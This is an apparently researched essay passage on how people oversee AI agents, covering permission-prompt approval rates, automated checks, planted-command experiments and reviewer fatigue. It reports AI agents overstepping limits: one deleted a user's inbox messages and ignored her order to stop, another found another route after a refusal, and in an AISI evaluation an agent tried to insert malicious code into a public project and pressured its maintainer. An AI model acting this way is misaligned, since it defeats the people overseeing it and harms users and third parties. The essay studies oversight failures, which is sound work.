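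The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. Each pause lets the user object without having to watch the agent work. But the agent decides when to pause, so it will not stop to ask about a mistake it doesn't suspect.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but its figures partly support this conclusion. In a sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If a person had to approve each action, more than 99% of the approvals would be for actions that could be undone, although someone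 would still have to notice a mistake to undo it.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% earlier in the year (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, much as doctors dismiss drug alerts.

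Users may well approve prompts without paying attention, but an approval rate can't prove it. An attentive user whose agent asks for something wrong 3% of the time would also approve 97% of prompts. Similarly, an override rate can't prove that doctors ignore their alerts.

Users' settings also affect which prompts they see. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Narrow rules remove prompts for harmless commands, which should lower the approval rate for the remaining prompts, but broad rules also remove prompts for dangerous commands, which should raise it.

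The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. They were 13 times as likely to refuse a plan as a permission prompt, so they were not simply in the habit of agreeing with the agent. A plan usually comes before the agent has done much work, is written in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion about. Anthropic found that, across about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which command to run. Permission prompts concern how to do the work, which users mostly leave to the agent.

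The 39% may include rejections by users who simply wanted a different feature or had changed their mind, so it doesn't measure how often vetoes were correct. Approving a good plan also gives limited protection, because the agent may depart from it, for example by attempting a destructive command halfway through. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, even when they were reviewing the finished work.

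### One dangerous command each

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a specially prepared project. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

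Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check that it offers in place of the prompts, and the check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Readers can calculate from the published counts how many commands both the testers and the check stopped.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
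| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they stopped

$$143 + 937 - 137 = 943$$

commands, or 89.6%. Adding the check to the testers would have stopped 800 more commands, while adding the testers to the check would have stopped only six more.

The testers caught only 5.2% of the commands that the check let through, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through, rather than 6. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to catch, so human review added less to the check than the testers' overall catch rate would suggest.

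These sums are reliable only if people would behave the same way after the check had filtered the prompts. They might look harder at the few that remained, or relax because a machine had approved them. Nobody in this experiment reviewed filtered prompts, so the 89.6% for the pair is calculated, not measured.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with alert fatigue, but some of it could be because the people who click fastest get through the most prompts.

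Programmers guarding their own work would probably do better than the testers, who had nothing at stake in an artificial project and could reasonably have assumed that no command there would do real damage. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result when it announced that the check would become the default. The experiment is strong evidence that a prompt can fail to make people read, but much weaker evidence that a typical professional would miss 86% of dangerous commands.

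### What the automated check can replace

The planted commands were dangerous no matter who had asked for them, but whether a real action is a mistake often depends on what the user meant. An earlier version of the check missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 actions from Anthropic employees' own sessions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

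In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. A human veto should be most valuable in such cases, because the user has independent information about what they intended. The experiment with 1,053 testers hardly measured the value of a veto in these cases.

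False alarms matter as well. In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4%. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous and the check stops 89% of them. It would make 89 correct blocks and about 400 needless ones, so about 18% of its blocks would be right. For the imaginary human reviewer described at the start, who wrongly blocked 2% of good actions, the figure was 4%. A needless block also does little harm here because the agent usually finds another way to continue, and repeated blocks bring the user back into the decision.

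Records from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and another AI model graded the harm.

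Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. It had earlier called the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". That is consistent with the experiment, in which most people did not review carefully. The check looks like a good substitute for clicking approve out of habit, but a doubtful one for review by an attentive person who knows the system.

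### Requests in plain language

People oversee AI agents better when they can understand the prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and spending. The assistant took 18 actions, each described in ordinary words. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

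One group approved or refused every action. In another, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18 | 60% |
| Model refers doubtful actions to the person | 10 | 54% |
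| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved 46% of them. When an automated check refers uncertain actions to a person, the protection it provides therefore depends on that person's decision.

People who set rules in advance might have avoided making decisions when tired, but they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That rate is high partly because the strictest people had chosen "never" and did not have to answer prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, since the group let through 60% of all unrequested actions, compared with 40% for people who decided each time. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already been careful, though Yan did not test this.

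Yan added participants to the rules group after the random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group did reliably worse than people who approved each action, but not reliably worse than the group with the model.

Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Between 84% and 100% of people who saw the prompt let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Far fewer let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Yan counted approving either action as a failure to block because neither was part of the assigned task, but a user might disagree. Participants also had no real money or privacy at risk in the simulation.

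Yan's participants stopped 60% of unrequested actions when they judged each one, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The people and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but the prompts probably account for some of the gap. Yan's prompts described the consequences in plain words, more than a third of the actions were unrequested, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous technical command among many safe ones.

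### Finished work that looks right

Many users judge an agent's result without checking the individual steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed a test that participants had to run on two others, and contained a defect that the test did not reveal on the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that passing the test did not guarantee correct code.

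In the first round, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% in the second round. Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, though they were no more likely to check the code. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt broke down, using 71 cases with a silent defect.

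| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, making 28 in all. The biggest drop-off was between doing some check and doing a useful one. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of a defect but did not realise what it meant.

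Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a silent defect. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Extra time probably helped them find defects, but fixing a defect also takes time, so the difference doesn't measure how much it helped.

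Visible failures made people more careful, though perhaps only until the next task went well. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only a hint that the effect fades this quickly.

Programmers who knew the language better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results.

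### How developers say they supervise

Interviews and a survey help explain why people accept so much. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer with three hours to deliver some work said they had the agent write the code, read none of it, and then tested whether it ran.

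People also claimed to read selectively. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. This is a reasonable use of limited attention, since a mistaken deletion usually does more harm than a mistaken read. But it depends on recognising a dangerous request at a glance, which the testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly failed to do. The survey figures are also self-reported and may not match what people do, and Dissanayake's participants were confident too.

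Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers worked. The developers often began supervising an agent before it started work, by listing files it must never delete, drafting a plan with it, and dividing the work into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watched it while it ran. Some had found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

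The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's finished code, which they found harder than reviewing their own. They hadn't written it, there was a lot of it, and they had to reread it after each correction because other parts might have changed. One developer read and approved every line because his colleagues would rely on him to know what it did. Others let the agent run freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on. Many used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Relying on tests would have missed every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

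In the survey by Salerno and colleagues a year later, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents while the agents were working. This can be consistent with the interviews, because someone who glances at the screen occasionally and steps in once every three sessions can truthfully report both rarely watching and sometimes interrupting.

### Stopping an agent that is already running

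Interrupting an agent works only if it stops when told to. In a 2026 incident that Yan recounts from a *Fast Company* report, a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

She had noticed the problem and had every right to stop the agent, but her order was only an instruction, and the agent did not follow it, just as it had not followed her earlier request to confirm first. As Yan points out, a system does not necessarily enforce a limit written in ordinary language. Cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox would not have depended on its cooperation.

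Refusing one action may not stop an agent from getting the same result another way. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several of an agent's requests during a debugging session. The agent stopped asking and tried another approach, and the developer could not tell whether it was consistent with the refusals. Users often want an agent to try something else, since there may be a safe way to finish the task. But someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may also mean that it should not get the password from anywhere else. A single "deny" button doesn't let the user specify whether the refusal covers only that action or other ways of getting the same result.

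In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a cyber security challenge, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to get malicious code into a real, public open-source software project and pressured its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer recognised the danger and refused.

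An outsider can only propose a change to a project like this, and the proposed code stayed out unless the maintainer approved it, so the maintainer could safely take as long as they needed. They could inspect the code itself without relying on anything the agent said about it, and pressure on them could not change what it contained. A member of the public who was also suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

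AISI's own staff were slower to notice. The agents' unauthorised activity ran from 25 to 28 July, and staff learned of it on the morning of the 28th, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. They began reviewing it within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Almost all of the delay therefore came before the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran, and has since said it is introducing some.

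The investigation found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and no evidence that they caused harm. The conditions were unusual, and a mistake in some runs' instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI said that human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome in several cases, and that no technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

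A faster stop would shorten only the last part of that hour. Even if staff could halt every agent within 30 seconds of giving the order, the delay before the order would remain. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so an agent working at that pace could finish most of a turn before the halt took effect. Such a stop could limit an attack that builds up over three days, but it would come too late to prevent a single deletion.

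### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill to do it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". No test before release can cover everything a flexible agent might do, they say, so someone has to judge its actions as it works. Its plans, commands and explanations arrive faster than anyone can read them, so the person overseeing it falls back on shortcuts such as trusting fluent text. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep that person's skills fresh, which is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to office work and programming.

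Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, one that process plants did not have. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, training could produce more of them, which would make the next review weaker still. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and no one has yet measured it in a deployed agent.

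The evidence for lost skill is suggestive but indirect. Much of it concerns people who use AI to write, learn or make decisions, including a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Such studies can show that people lose practice when a machine does the work, but not that supervising an agent has an effect of its own. The paper also draws on the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote, so the two sources are not fully independent.

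In the programming experiment, participants who often delegated long tasks to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than those who seldom did, which is evidence against a rapid loss of skill. But the experiment tested only 36 people, once each, so it couldn't detect a slow decline. Skilled programmers did much better, which suggests that losing skill would matter, and one person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed beforehand said that their coding was getting rusty because AI wrote everything.

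Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a long task. The improvement from 28% to 51% after a single round of results gives the objection some support, because it suggests that people can quickly learn to check better when they find out what they missed. People seldom get such prompt feedback in ordinary work, where a defect may go unnoticed for months.

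Better explanations and logs help but may not solve the problem, according to Mitchell and colleagues, because a tired person may not read them and an explanation can itself mislead. In Salerno's survey, 42% of respondents sometimes skimped on or skipped reviewing an agent's reasoning because of fatigue, too little time or too much information, while 58% wanted lasting logs. People may prefer a record they can search after something goes wrong to more text to monitor.

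The paper argues that nobody has yet demonstrated agents aligned well enough to make oversight unnecessary, and that training on human approval can't guarantee such agents if the people approving have stopped paying attention.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, including regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that tracking reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, which would help test their thesis. An employer who planted comparable errors every month could see whether the same reviewers caught fewer over time, and whether the decline was smaller among those who still did some of the work by hand.
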